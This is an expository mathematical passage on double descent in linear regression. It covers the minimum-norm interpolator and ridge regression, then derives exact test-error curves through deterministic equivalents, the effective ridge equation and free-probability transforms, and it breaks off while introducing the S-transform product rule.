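# Double Descent in Linear Regression: Exact Test-Error Curves from Random Matrices and Free Probability

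## Fitting more parameters than data points

Double descent is a pattern in a statistical model's test error, which is its error on examples outside the training data. As the number of parameters grows, the test error falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the smallest model size that can fit the training data exactly. Statistics courses traditionally teach only the part of the curve before this threshold, where the best size is between models too small to capture real structure and models so large that they fit noise. Large neural networks routinely reach zero training error and still predict well. *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with the textbook corollary that a model with zero training error will usually predict badly.

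No complete theory explains this for neural networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) lists linear regression, random features and kernel methods as the cases with a rigorous description of the curve. Linear regression is the simplest of the three. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it is useful because it isolates one mechanism behind the peak in a setting where the error can be computed.

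### The linear model and its estimators

Suppose there are n training examples. Each has a row of d numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), its features, and a label y. The linear model assumes

y = x·θ* + ε,

where θ* is a list of d unknown coefficients, x·θ* means x₁θ*₁ + … + x_dθ*_d, and ε is label noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of x. Stacking the rows gives an n × d matrix X, and stacking the labels gives a column y. Every feature has one coefficient, so d counts features and parameters alike, and d/n measures the size of the model relative to the data.

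If the features have mean zero, the population covariance Σ is the d × d matrix whose (i, j) entry is the average of x_i x_j over the distribution of examples. Its eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d are perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue s_i is the variance along v_i. We can't observe Σ, only the sample covariance Σ̂ = XᵀX/n, which takes the same averages over the n training examples (Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped). Most of the mathematics of double descent concerns how these two matrices differ.

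Least squares chooses the θ that minimises the mean squared training error (1/n)‖y − Xθ‖², where ‖·‖² is a sum of squares. When d ≤ n and no feature is a combination of the others on the training data, there is one minimiser, θ̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. When d > n, the system Xθ = y has more unknowns than equations. Barring coincidences among the examples it has infinitely many solutions, all with zero training error and all different on new data, so something has to pick one. The minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients:

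θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Ridge regression handles both cases with one formula. It minimises (1/n)‖y − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖², where the ridge penalty λ > 0 sets the price of large coefficients, and the solution is

θ̂_λ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

with I the identity matrix. (Papers that leave out the 1/n have penalties n times as large.) As λ shrinks to zero, θ̂_λ tends to ordinary least squares when d ≤ n and to the minimum-norm interpolator when d > n. Hence the name "ridgeless" in the title of Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

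Preferring the smallest coefficients may look arbitrary, but gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most neural network training, makes the same choice without any instruction to do so. Start at θ = 0 and repeat

θ ← θ + t Xᵀ(y − Xθ)

with a small step size t. Each step adds a weighted sum of the rows of X, so θ never leaves the set of such sums, the row space. Hastie and colleagues recall that the steps converge to a least squares solution as long as t is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. Any other exact fit differs from this one by some vector u with Xu = 0, which means that u is perpendicular to every row. By Pythagoras, ‖θ̂ + u‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + ‖u‖², so the fit inside the row space is the shortest. The start at zero matters here: whatever part of the starting point lies outside the row space stays there for ever.

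### Excess test error and its two terms

Even the true θ* has a mean squared test error of σ², because new labels are noisy too. The excess test error is what an estimator adds to that floor:

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*) = Σᵢ sᵢ (vᵢ·(θ̂ − θ*))²,

where the Σᵢ on the right is a sum over the d eigenvectors. A mistake in the coefficients is expensive along directions where the features vary a lot and cheap along the others.

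Now hold the training inputs X fixed and average over the label noise. The excess error splits into a signal term, which is the error that would remain with noiseless labels, and a noise term, the error that would arise if θ* were zero and the labels were pure noise. For the minimum-norm fit Hastie and colleagues give

signal term = θ*ᵀ Π Σ Π θ*,  noise term = (σ²/n) tr(Σ̂⁺Σ).

Π projects a vector onto the directions perpendicular to every training row, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Σ̂⁺ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂ and leaves the zeros unchanged. Below the threshold, the training rows normally span every direction, so Π is zero and all the excess error comes from noise. Above the threshold, at least d − n directions are missing from the data, and the estimator sets the coefficient on each to zero. The noise term divides by the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂, so one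 very small eigenvalue can make the term very large.

Hastie and colleagues call these two terms bias and variance, as does Bach (2023) in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*. But Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, also averages over training inputs before computing the bias. Take uncorrelated features of equal variance, twice as many features as examples, and ‖θ*‖² = 1. In large dimensions the signal term is 1/2. Nakkiran's bias is only 1/4, because averaging θ̂ over many training sets cancels the errors that differ from one set of inputs to the next. The other 1/4 counts as variance. The total is the same under both definitions, but a statement such as "the variance causes the peak" can mean different things in different papers.

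### Three data points

A case small enough to check by hand already has the peak. Let there be six uncorrelated features of variance one, so that Σ = I. The label is the first feature plus noise, which is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal odds (σ² = 0.25). The training inputs are:

| Example | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
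| C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the noise is +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, which makes the labels 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. With only the first two features, least squares gives the coefficients (1.5, −0.5) and misses example C by 0.5.

With three features, there is exactly one perfect fit, and it is a very poor one. Example C's only nonzero value among these features is 0.1 in the third, and its label is 0.5, so the third coefficient must be 5. To fit A and B as well, the first two coefficients must be −3.5 and −5.5, but their true values are 1 and 0.

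With all six features, C's label can come from x₄ and x₆ instead. The minimum-norm fit is about (0.30, −0.10, 0.21, 0.64, −0.19, 0.16), and the sum of squared coefficients drops from 67.5 to 0.61. Averaged over the possible noise values, the errors are:

| Parameters | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX | Training error | Signal term | Noise term | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
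| 3 | 0.0033 | 0 | 0 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.02 |

Guessing zero for every label gives an excess error of 1. The six-parameter model therefore does far better than the three-parameter model, but worse than the two-parameter model and slightly worse than guessing zero. The second descent need not reach a lower error than the first. Here it cannot, because the two-parameter model already contains the only feature that matters, and three examples are too few to locate one direction among six.

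### The curve in experiments

Belkin and colleagues fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits with a growing number of random features. The test error followed the usual U shape, peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and then dropped below the bottom of the U. They explain this in the same way as the toy example above, where extra features allow more exact fits, so the exact fit with the smallest coefficient norm has a smaller norm. The preprint, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, includes a fit to ten points whose coefficient norm (the root of the sum of squares, rescaled for the number of features) is about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000.

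Test error can peak without random features. In *Double Descent Demystified*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) found a sharp spike at n = d when they ran plain linear regression on each of three public data sets, covering life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes. They trace the spike to a product of three factors: a direction in which the training inputs barely vary, label errors that line up with that direction, and test inputs that vary along it. The peak disappeared when they removed any one of these, for instance by discarding the small eigenvalues or by replacing the labels with perfectly linear ones. The label errors can come from random noise or from a curved relationship that a linear model cannot capture.

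The weak direction appears at n = d because the last example has to supply the one direction that the other n − 1 have not covered. Most of its length lies in directions already covered, so it usually adds very little in the missing one, like the 0.1 in example C. Further examples strengthen that direction. When there are many more features than examples, each new example can extend into many uncovered directions.

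### Model size and sample size

We can cross the threshold by increasing the number of parameters with the data fixed, or by adding data with the number of parameters fixed. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) calls the resulting plots feature curves and learning curves, respectively. More recent papers use the terms model-wise and sample-wise double descent, and epoch-wise double descent when the horizontal axis is training time.

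When test error is plotted against sample size, the overparameterised regime is on the left. Nakkiran fixed d = 1,000 uncorrelated features with ‖θ*‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, then increased n. The test error fell, rose to a peak at n = 1,000 and fell again. By his approximate formula, the error starts rising at about 900 examples, so collecting more data from there up to 1,000 makes the predictions worse.

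Curves that plot test error against model size need more careful interpretation. In much of the theory, changing d also changes Σ and θ*, so each point on the curve belongs to a different prediction problem, whereas a practitioner who enlarges a model still has the same task. For this reason, Bach argues that most of the linear regression analysis by Hastie and colleagues does not really yield a double descent curve. The formulas are valid at every value of d/n, but treating the curve as the test error of a single growing model requires a further argument.

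### From 1989 to the name

The peak was known long before it was named. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and co-authors trained classifiers on artificial data by minimum-norm regression and found double descent as the number of examples increased. In 1990 Opper and co-authors proved, for particular settings with infinitely many features, that the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as n/d moves away from 1. In 1998 Raudys and Duin analysed the peak for a closely related classifier, and Skurichina and Duin showed that adding random features could improve a classifier at n = d. In 2000 Duin published curves for real data, plotted against the number of features, that look much like the modern ones.

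Belkin and colleagues coined "double descent" and also found the pattern in two-layer neural networks and random forests. They suggested that statisticians might have missed it because classical work used small, fixed sets of features, richer models nearly always came with a penalty that flattens the peak, and the peak is narrow enough to fall between two tested model sizes. Loog and colleagues replied in a letter to the same journal that people had not missed it, but granted that the new findings went significantly further than minimum-norm regression. They added that some methods seem to have no peak, including the linear support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the margin between classes. Soon after the pattern was named, Hastie and colleagues published exact analyses of regression, as did Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) in *Two models of double descent for weak features*.

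### Why large dimensions help

The figure of 75.5 in the toy example depends heavily on one entry. If example C's third feature were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the noise term at three parameters would be 3.5. No useful formula can predict the error for a particular data set this small.

Large data sets are easier to analyze. The noise term is built from sums over the eigenvalues of Σ̂, and when there are thousands of them, no single one matters much unless d/n is very close to 1. Their histogram is nearly the same for every draw of the data, so averages over it barely fluctuate. This becomes exact in the proportional limit, where n and d grow together while d/n stays fixed. Bach also assumes that the eigenvalue histogram of Σ and the distribution of θ*'s squared length over the eigenvectors both converge as d grows. The limiting formulas are also useful at finite sizes. Nakkiran found that they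 agree closely with simulations at d = 1,000, and Hastie and colleagues prove error bounds for finite n and d, provided d/n stays away from 1.

The textbook limit, in which d stays fixed while n grows, can't describe the threshold because d/n goes to zero and Σ̂ converges to Σ. In the proportional limit, Σ̂ stays far from Σ however much data there is. At d = 2n, for example, at least half the eigenvalues of Σ̂ are zero even if every eigenvalue of Σ is one. But the mismatch becomes predictable, and its effect on the errors is largely the same as replacing Σ̂ with Σ and increasing the ridge penalty to a larger value κ, called the effective ridge.

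## Replacing a random covariance matrix by a fixed one

The errors of ridge regression depend on Σ̂ mainly through the inverse of Σ̂ + λI. To find a non-random substitute for this inverse, we can remove one training example and see what changes.

### Ridge errors as traces

The inverse

R = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹

is the resolvent of Σ̂. It has the same eigenvectors as Σ̂, and an eigenvalue μ of Σ̂ becomes 1/(μ + λ). Putting y = Xθ* + ε into the ridge solution gives

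θ̂_λ − θ* = −λRθ* + RXᵀε/n.

The two terms of the excess test error are then

signal term = λ² θ*ᵀRΣRθ*,  noise term = (σ²/n) tr(ΣRΣ̂R).

The signal term is also a trace, because uᵀAu = tr(uuᵀA) for any vector u and matrix A. So if we can predict traces of products of R with other matrices, we can predict the test error.

The noise term needs only one copy of R. Since Σ̂R = I − λR, the product RΣ̂R equals R − λR², and this is the derivative of λR with respect to λ. Hence

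noise term = (σ²/n) · d/dλ [λ tr(ΣR)].

*Mitigating multiple descents* (2022) uses the same derivative. The signal term is harder, because Σ sits between two copies of R. We can't reorder the product to bring the copies together, because Σ and Σ̂ usually have different eigenvectors.

The simplest trace is (1/d) tr R, the average of 1/(μ + λ) over the eigenvalues μ of Σ̂. Replacing −λ with z gives the average of 1/(μ − z), which is the Stieltjes transform of the eigenvalue histogram. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) uses the opposite sign. The transform contains the same information as the histogram. Its expansion in powers of 1/z has the averages of μ, μ², μ³, … as coefficients, and its values at complex z near the real line give the density. For ridge regression, negative values of z are enough.

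### What "equivalent" means

Let A be a random d × d matrix and B a non-random one. B is a deterministic equivalent of A, in symbols A ≃ B, if

tr(M(A − B)) → 0

as the dimensions grow, for every sequence of non-random test matrices M of bounded size. With M = I/d, this means that A and B have the same average eigenvalue in the limit. With M = uuᵀ for a fixed unit vector u, it means that uᵀAu and uᵀBu agree.

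Definitions of deterministic equivalence differ in how they bound the size of M. Dobriban and Sheng (2018), in *Distributed linear regression by averaging*, developed a "calculus of deterministic equivalents" to find how much accuracy a regression loses when several machines each fit part of the data. Their definition, as restated in *Ridge Regression* (2019), requires the trace norm of M, the sum of its singular values, to stay bounded. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) instead bounds the root of the sum of squared entries, which allows more test matrices. Atanasov and colleagues divide the trace by d and bound the largest singular value of M. Their version works for averages over eigenvalues, but for M = uuᵀ it holds for any B, because a bounded number divided by d goes to zero. The signal term for a particular θ*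 involves this kind of test matrix, so it needs one of the stronger definitions.

Equivalent matrices can have quite different eigenvalues. Take Σ = I, d = 2n and λ = 1. The result derived below gives R ≃ 0.707 I, whose eigenvalues are all 0.707. But at least half the eigenvalues of Σ̂ are zero, so at least half the eigenvalues of R are exactly 1, and the others average about 0.414. A fixed unit vector u has components along all the eigenvectors of R, so uᵀRu is near 0.707. If we instead choose u after seeing the data, we can make it perpendicular to every training input, and then uᵀRu is 1, which is why M must not depend on the data.

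We also can't multiply equivalents. In the same example, the square of 0.707 I is 0.5 I, but the average eigenvalue of R² is about 0.604. If A ≃ B for every λ, though, their derivatives with respect to λ are also equivalent under mild conditions.

### Leaving one example out

Write aᵢ for the i-th training input as a column of d numbers, so that Σ̂ is the average of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ. The argument here follows the appendix of Bach, which in turn follows a 1995 proof by Silverstein, with the steps in a slightly different order. Take example i out of the sum, but keep dividing by n:

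R₋ᵢ = (Σ̂ − aᵢaᵢᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹.

The matrix inversion lemma relates the two resolvents:

Raᵢ = R₋ᵢaᵢ / (1 + qᵢ),  where qᵢ = aᵢᵀR₋ᵢaᵢ/n.

To check this, multiply R₋ᵢaᵢ by Σ̂ + λI, which is the inverse of R₋ᵢ plus aᵢaᵢᵀ/n. The result is aᵢ(1 + qᵢ).

The lemma also implies that adding example i to a ridge model's training set and retraining divides the model's error on that example by 1 + qᵢ. So qᵢ measures how strongly training on example i pulls the fit towards it.

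We next show that qᵢ is nearly the same for every example. Suppose that aᵢ = Σ^½zᵢ, where the entries of zᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance one. Then qᵢ = zᵢᵀNzᵢ/n with N = Σ^½R₋ᵢΣ^½. Since R₋ᵢ does not depend on example i, N is independent of zᵢ and we can treat it as fixed. Each squared entry of zᵢ has mean one and each product of two different entries has mean zero, so zᵢᵀNzᵢ has mean tr N = tr(ΣR₋ᵢ). This mean is of order d, while the fluctuations are only of order √d. For example, the squared length of a vector of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers has mean 1,000 and standard deviation about 45.

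After division by n, the fluctuations are of order 1/√n. Putting example i back changes tr(ΣR₋ᵢ) by a bounded amount, which also vanishes after division by n. So every qᵢ is close to

q = tr(ΣR)/n.

The argument requires aᵢ and R₋ᵢ to be independent. R depends on aᵢ, so using it in place of R₋ᵢ would give aᵢᵀRaᵢ/n = qᵢ/(1 + qᵢ), which is noticeably smaller than qᵢ.

Now look at Σ̂R, which is the average of aᵢaᵢᵀR over the examples. By the lemma, this is the average of aᵢaᵢᵀR₋ᵢ/(1 + qᵢ). Inside a trace with a fixed matrix, we can replace qᵢ by q, aᵢaᵢᵀ by its mean Σ, and R₋ᵢ by R:

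Σ̂R ≃ ΣR/(1 + q).

But Σ̂R + λR = I by the definition of R. Therefore (Σ/(1 + q) + λI)R ≃ I, and

R ≃ (Σ/(1 + q) + λI)⁻¹.

Setting κ = λ(1 + q) turns this into the basic equivalent:

(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≃ (κ/λ)(Σ + κI)⁻¹.

There is an even simpler version without the factor κ/λ. Multiply both sides by λ and subtract from I, and the result is

Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≃ Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹.

The left-hand side is the matrix that ridge regression applies to θ* when the labels have no noise. So along an eigenvector of Σ with variance s, the fit recovers on average a fraction s/(s + κ) of the true coefficient. This fraction is close to 1 when s is well above κ and close to 0 when s is well below it. Atanasov and colleagues therefore call κ a "signal capture threshold".

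### The equation for the effective ridge

So far κ depends on q, and q = tr(ΣR)/n still contains the random matrix R. But the basic equivalent applies to this trace too, with Σ/n as the test matrix. Define the degrees of freedom

df1(κ) = tr(Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹), the sum of s/(s + κ) over the eigenvalues s of Σ,

df2(κ) = tr(Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻²), the sum of the squares of the same fractions.

Then q ≈ (κ/λ) df1(κ)/n. Putting this into κ = λ + λq gives κ = λ + κ df1(κ)/n, or

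λ = κ(1 − df1(κ)/n).

This equation depends only on the eigenvalues of Σ, the penalty λ and the sample size n. For every λ > 0, it has exactly one positive solution. Dividing by κ gives λ/κ + df1(κ)/n = 1, and the left-hand side falls steadily from infinity to zero as κ grows, so it equals 1 exactly once. The solution is larger than λ, and Bach shows that the difference is at most tr(Σ)/n.

Both df1 and df2 are soft counts of the directions with variance above κ. At κ = 1, an eigenvalue of 10 adds 0.91 to df1 and 0.83 to df2, while an eigenvalue of 0.1 adds 0.09 and 0.008. df2 is the sharper count and never exceeds df1. (Atanasov and colleagues divide both by the number of features, so their values lie between 0 and 1.)

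We can also estimate κ without knowing Σ. Bach computes tr(Σ̂R) in two ways, once from the leave-one-out formula and once from the n × n matrix XXᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀX. Comparing them gives

1/κ ≈ tr((XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹),

so the training inputs are enough.

### Solving it for identity covariance

When Σ = I, every eigenvalue is 1 and df1(κ) = d/(1 + κ). Multiplying the equation for κ by 1 + κ gives a quadratic,

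κ² + (1 − d/n − λ)κ − λ = 0.

Its two roots multiply to −λ, so one is negative and the other is the effective ridge, which Bach gives as

κ = ½ [λ − (1 − d/n) + √((1 − d/n − λ)² + 4λ)].

For d/n = 2 and λ = 1, this is ½(2 + √8) = 2.414. As a check, df1/n is then 2/3.414 = 0.586, and 2.414 × (1 − 0.586) is 1, as it should be. For d/n = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, κ is ½(−0.4 + √0.56) = 0.174. The table shows what happens as the penalty shrinks:

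| λ | κ at d/n = 0.5 | κ at d/n = 1 | κ at d/n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.281 | 1.618 | 2.414 |
| 0.1 | 0.174 | 0.370 | 1.184 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.105 | 1.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 1.002 |
| limit as λ → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At λ = 0 the quadratic becomes κ(κ + 1 − d/n) = 0, with roots 0 and d/n − 1. When d < n, the effective ridge κ goes to zero with λ and is about λ/(1 − d/n) for small λ. When d > n, κ tends to d/n − 1 as λ goes to zero, so the minimum-norm interpolator behaves in part like a ridge fit with a positive penalty. When d = n, κ goes to zero at the slower rate √λ.

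Other covariances follow the same pattern. If d < n, then df1(κ) is below n for every κ, so the factor 1 − df1(κ)/n stays away from zero and κ has to vanish with λ. In this case the basic equivalent becomes

Σ̂⁻¹ ≃ Σ⁻¹/(1 − d/n).

With nine features for every ten examples, for instance, the inverse of the sample covariance is about ten times too large, even though Σ̂ itself is right on average. If d > n and Σ is invertible, κ can't go to zero, because df1(κ) would then approach d and the right-hand side of the equation would be negative. Instead, for the minimum-norm fit, κ approaches the threshold where df1(κ), the soft count of directions, equals the number of examples n.

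### Products of two resolvents

The signal term contains RΣR, and the average eigenvalue of R² has already shown that we can't just insert the basic equivalent twice. For any fixed matrix B of bounded size, the correct formula is

RBR ≃ (κ/λ)² (Σ + κI)⁻¹ (B + bΣ) (Σ + κI)⁻¹,  where b = tr(BΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²) / (n − df2(κ)).

This is Bach's formula with the terms collected. Without bΣ, it would be the product of two separate equivalents.

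The extra term arises because both copies of R come from the same data. Bach writes R as its equivalent times I − Δ, where Δ is an average over examples of small errors, each containing the factor aᵢaᵢᵀ − Σ. A single Δ is negligible inside a trace because these factors have mean zero. With two resolvents, Δ appears twice, which gives a sum over pairs of examples. Pairs of different examples still average out, but when the same example appears in both places, the product of its two errors has a nonzero mean. There are only n such pairs, but each contributes a product of two traces divided by n², and each trace can be as large as order d, so the total can be as large as the main term.

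*Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) uses physics terms for the two parts. The "disconnected" part comes from averaging the two resolvents separately, and the "connected" part comes from averaging them together.

To find the denominator, Bach uses a case where the answer is already available. When B = I, the product is R², which is minus the derivative of R with respect to λ, so its equivalent follows from differentiating the basic one. This brings in the rate at which κ changes with λ. Each eigenvalue s contributes sκ/(s + κ) to κ df1(κ), and the derivative of this with respect to κ is s²/(s + κ)². The derivative of κ df1(κ) is therefore df2(κ). Differentiating λ = κ − κ df1(κ)/n then gives

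dκ/dλ = 1/(1 − df2(κ)/n) = n/(n − df2(κ)).

This slope is the amplification factor. It is large when a tiny change in the penalty λ changes the effective ridge κ a lot. When Σ = I and d = n, κ is close to √λ, and the factor is about 5.5 at λ = 0.01 and 50.5 at λ = 0.0001.

For the signal term there is a shorter route. Stark and Dörnemann (2026), in *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, first exchange the Σ in the middle for Σ̂. The leave-one-out formula shows why this works. RΣ̂R is the average of RaᵢaᵢᵀR, and each Raᵢ brings a factor 1/(1 + q), which is λ/κ. So

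RΣ̂R ≃ (λ/κ)² RΣR.

The left-hand side is the derivative of λR, as in the noise term, and λR ≃ κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹. Differentiating gives

RΣR ≃ (κ/λ)² · Σ(Σ + κI)⁻² · dκ/dλ.

Both parts of the test error now follow:

signal term ≈ κ² θ*ᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²θ* / (1 − df2(κ)/n),

noise term ≈ (σ²/n) df2(κ) / (1 − df2(κ)/n).

Bach compares these formulas with the textbook case in which the test inputs are the training inputs. The formulas there are the same, except that Σ̂ replaces Σ, λ replaces κ, and there is no amplification factor. Testing on new inputs therefore raises the penalty from λ to κ and multiplies the error by the amplification factor. Inserting the basic equivalent twice into the signal term would give the larger penalty but miss the amplification.

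In the example with Σ = I, d = 2n and λ = 1, df2/n is 0.172 and the amplification factor is 1.207. If ‖θ*‖² = 1, the signal term is 0.5 × 1.207 = 0.604. As λ goes to zero, κ tends to 1 and the factor to 2, so the signal term tends to 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The separate averages contribute 1/4, which is Nakkiran's bias, and the extra term contributes the other 1/4, which he counts as variance.

### Assumptions

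Bach assumes that X = ZΣ^½, where the entries of Z are independent with mean zero, variance one and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian (random signs, for example). Besides the proportional limit and the convergence conditions mentioned earlier, he assumes that the eigenvalues of Σ stay between two positive bounds.

Stark and Dörnemann assume much less. The entries of Z need bounded fourth moments but not identical distributions, Σ may have zero eigenvalues, and d/n only has to stay between two positive constants and may be at or near 1. Under these conditions they also bound the error at finite n. However, the penalty must stay above a fixed positive constant, so the ridgeless limit needs a further argument. For d > n, Bach uses the fact that XXᵀ remains invertible at λ = 0.

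The argument depends mainly on qᵢ being nearly the same for every example. If a random half of the inputs were twice as long as the rest, their qᵢ would be four times as large. We could then no longer replace every qᵢ by a single q, so knowing Σ would not be enough to find the test error. *High-dimensional analysis of ridge regression for non-identically distributed data* (2024) allows examples to have different distributions and derives an equivalent for the diagonal of the resolvent.

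The entries don't have to be independent, however. *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (Kamisoyama, Nagano and Terashi, 2026) uses features that are smooth functions of a Gaussian vector, meaning that a small change in the vector can't change the features by much. Quadratic forms in such features also concentrate, even though the features may depend on one another in complicated ways. In simulations of quantum circuits with three and five qubits, which produce at most 64 and 1,024 features, the predicted test errors were close to the measured ones.

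### Origins, and a gap in a standard proof

Marchenko and Pastur found the limiting eigenvalue distribution of sample covariance matrices in 1967. Hachem, Loubaton and Najim developed deterministic equivalents for averaged traces of resolvents in 2007. Rubio and Mestre published a theorem for general test matrices in 2011, and Dobriban and Sheng built their calculus on that theorem.

Stark and Dörnemann found that the proof of Rubio and Mestre's theorem uses a false lemma in the step that replaces aᵢaᵢᵀ by Σ. When the test matrix is the identity, the error from each example is small compared with the trace, but with a test matrix such as θ*θ*ᵀ, the error from one example can be as large as the quantity we want, and the errors become small only when averaged over all n examples. The lemma states that such averages vanish whenever the matrix in each quadratic form depends only on the other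 examples. Its proof treats the errors as if each matrix depended only on earlier examples, but a leave-one-out matrix also depends on later ones.

Their counterexample uses two random signs per example. The matrix for example i has zeros on the diagonal, and each of its other two entries is half the product of all the other examples' signs. The quadratic form multiplies this product by example i's own two signs, so it always equals the product of all 2n signs. All n errors are identical, so their average is +1 or −1 for every n.

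The paper lists Dobriban and Sheng's work among those that use the lemma, but stresses that the counterexample doesn't make the conclusions of those works false. Resolvents have more structure than the lemma assumes, because removing one further example barely changes them, and this limits how strongly the errors can depend on each other. Stark and Dörnemann use this property to prove the equivalent for sample covariance matrices independently. Atanasov and colleagues use the S-transform from free probability to obtain the equation for κ without removing examples.

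## The same equation from free probability

The leave-one-out argument treats Σ̂ as a sum over examples. We can also write it as a product. With X = ZΣ^½ as before,

Σ̂ = Σ^½ W Σ^½,  where W = ZᵀZ/n.

W is the sample covariance we would get if the features were uncorrelated with variance one. Its average is I, so Atanasov and colleagues treat Σ̂ as the population covariance multiplied by noise. If the entries of Z are standard normal, W is a white Wishart matrix.

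The eigenvalues of Σ̂ depend on the eigenvalues of Σ and W and on how their eigenvectors are related. Free probability covers the case where one set of eigenvectors points in random directions relative to the other.

### Freeness

The average eigenvalue of a d × d matrix A is τ(A) = tr(A)/d. For matrices, τ is the counterpart of the mean of a random number.

If a and b are independent random numbers with mean zero, the mean of abab is the mean of a² times the mean of b², because we can reorder the product. Matrices don't allow this. If A and B are free and τ(A) = τ(B) = 0, then

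τ(AABB) = τ(A²)τ(B²),  but  τ(ABAB) = 0.

For a two-dimensional example, let A be diagonal with entries 1 and −1, and let B be the same matrix with its axes rotated by an angle φ. Then τ(ABAB) = cos 4φ. At φ = 0 the matrices commute and the value is 1, the same as for two independent random signs. The average over all angles is 0. In two dimensions a single rotation can give any value between −1 and 1, but in high dimensions almost every rotation gives a value close to 0.

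The general definition extends this to longer products. A and B are free if τ of a product is zero whenever its factors alternate between polynomials in A and polynomials in B and τ of each factor is zero. Random matrices normally satisfy this only in the limit of large dimension.

Dan Voiculescu created free probability in the 1980s to study algebras of operators, and around 1991 he discovered that many kinds of large random matrices become free (Speicher, 2019, *Free Probability Theory*). The word "free" comes from group theory, where subgroups are free if no alternating product of their non-trivial elements equals the identity.

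Freeness is useful because it determines every mixed average from the separate ones. We subtract the averages from A and B, expand, and drop the terms that vanish. For two matrices with any averages, the result is

τ(AB) = τ(A)τ(B),

τ(ABAB) = τ(A²)τ(B)² + τ(A)²τ(B²) − τ(A)²τ(B)².

The first rule is the same as for independent numbers and the second is not. For a white Wishart matrix, τ(W) = 1 and τ(W²) = 1 + d/n, so putting A = Σ and B = W gives

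τ(Σ̂²) = τ(Σ²) + (d/n) τ(Σ)².

Sampling noise does not change the average eigenvalue, but it adds (d/n)τ(Σ)² to the variance of the eigenvalues. When Σ = I and there are as many features as examples (d = n), the eigenvalues of Σ̂ have variance 1, even though those of Σ all equal 1.

### Why random rotation is enough

Let O be a uniformly random rotation matrix. Replacing B with OBOᵀ keeps its eigenvalues and gives it random eigenvectors. Since no direction is special, the average of OBOᵀ over rotations is a multiple of the identity, and comparing traces shows that it is τ(B)I. For the same reason, if τ(B) = 0, the average of OBOᵀ A OBOᵀ is close to τ(A)τ(B²)I in high dimensions. If τ(A) is also zero, this average is nearly zero, and so is τ(ABAB) with OBOᵀ in place of B.

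Speicher proves the general statement for any two sequences of fixed matrices whose eigenvalue histograms converge. He expands the average of a long alternating product into a sum over pairs of permutations. No term grows with the dimension, and every term that survives in the limit contains the trace of a single factor on its own, so all the surviving terms are zero if every factor has τ = 0.

A white Wishart matrix W is asymptotically free of any fixed Σ, without an added rotation. Rotating a vector of independent standard normals doesn't change its distribution, so the eigenvectors of W already point in uniformly random directions.

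### Transforms for sums and products

Expanding products one at a time is slow. Voiculescu's transforms handle all the averages at once.

For sums, let g_A(z) = τ((zI − A)⁻¹), which is the Stieltjes transform up to sign. The R-transform of A, written r_A to keep it apart from the resolvent R, is the function that satisfies

g_A(z) = 1/(z − r_A(g_A(z))).

If A and B are free, then r_{A+B} = r_A + r_B. The coefficients of the power series of r, called free cumulants, therefore add, just as ordinary cumulants do for independent random variables.

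The R-transform of W follows from this rule. W is the sum of n matrices, one for each example, and each has a single nonzero eigenvalue close to d/n in a random direction. Solving the definition for one of these gives an R-transform of about (1/n)/(1 − (d/n)g), so the sum has

r_W(g) = 1/(1 − (d/n)g).

Substituting this into the definition gives a quadratic equation for g_W, and its solution contains Marchenko and Pastur's eigenvalue density.

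For products, take a matrix A with no negative eigenvalues and define

f_A(λ) = τ(A(A + λI)⁻¹),

the average of μ/(μ + λ) over its eigenvalues μ. For the population covariance, this is df1(λ)/d. To get the S-transform at a number t between −1 and 0, find the penalty λ at which f_A(λ) = −t and set

S_A(t) = (1 + t)/(−tλ).

The minus signs are a convention from the older literature. It is easier to see what S does after solving for f:

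f_A(λ) = 1/(1 + λS_A(−f_A(λ))).

If A = cI, then f_A(λ) = c/(c + λ) and S_A = 1/c for every t. For other matrices, 1/S is the size of the multiple of the identity that would give the same f at that penalty. Multiples of the identity obviously multiply. For free matrices the S-transforms still do:

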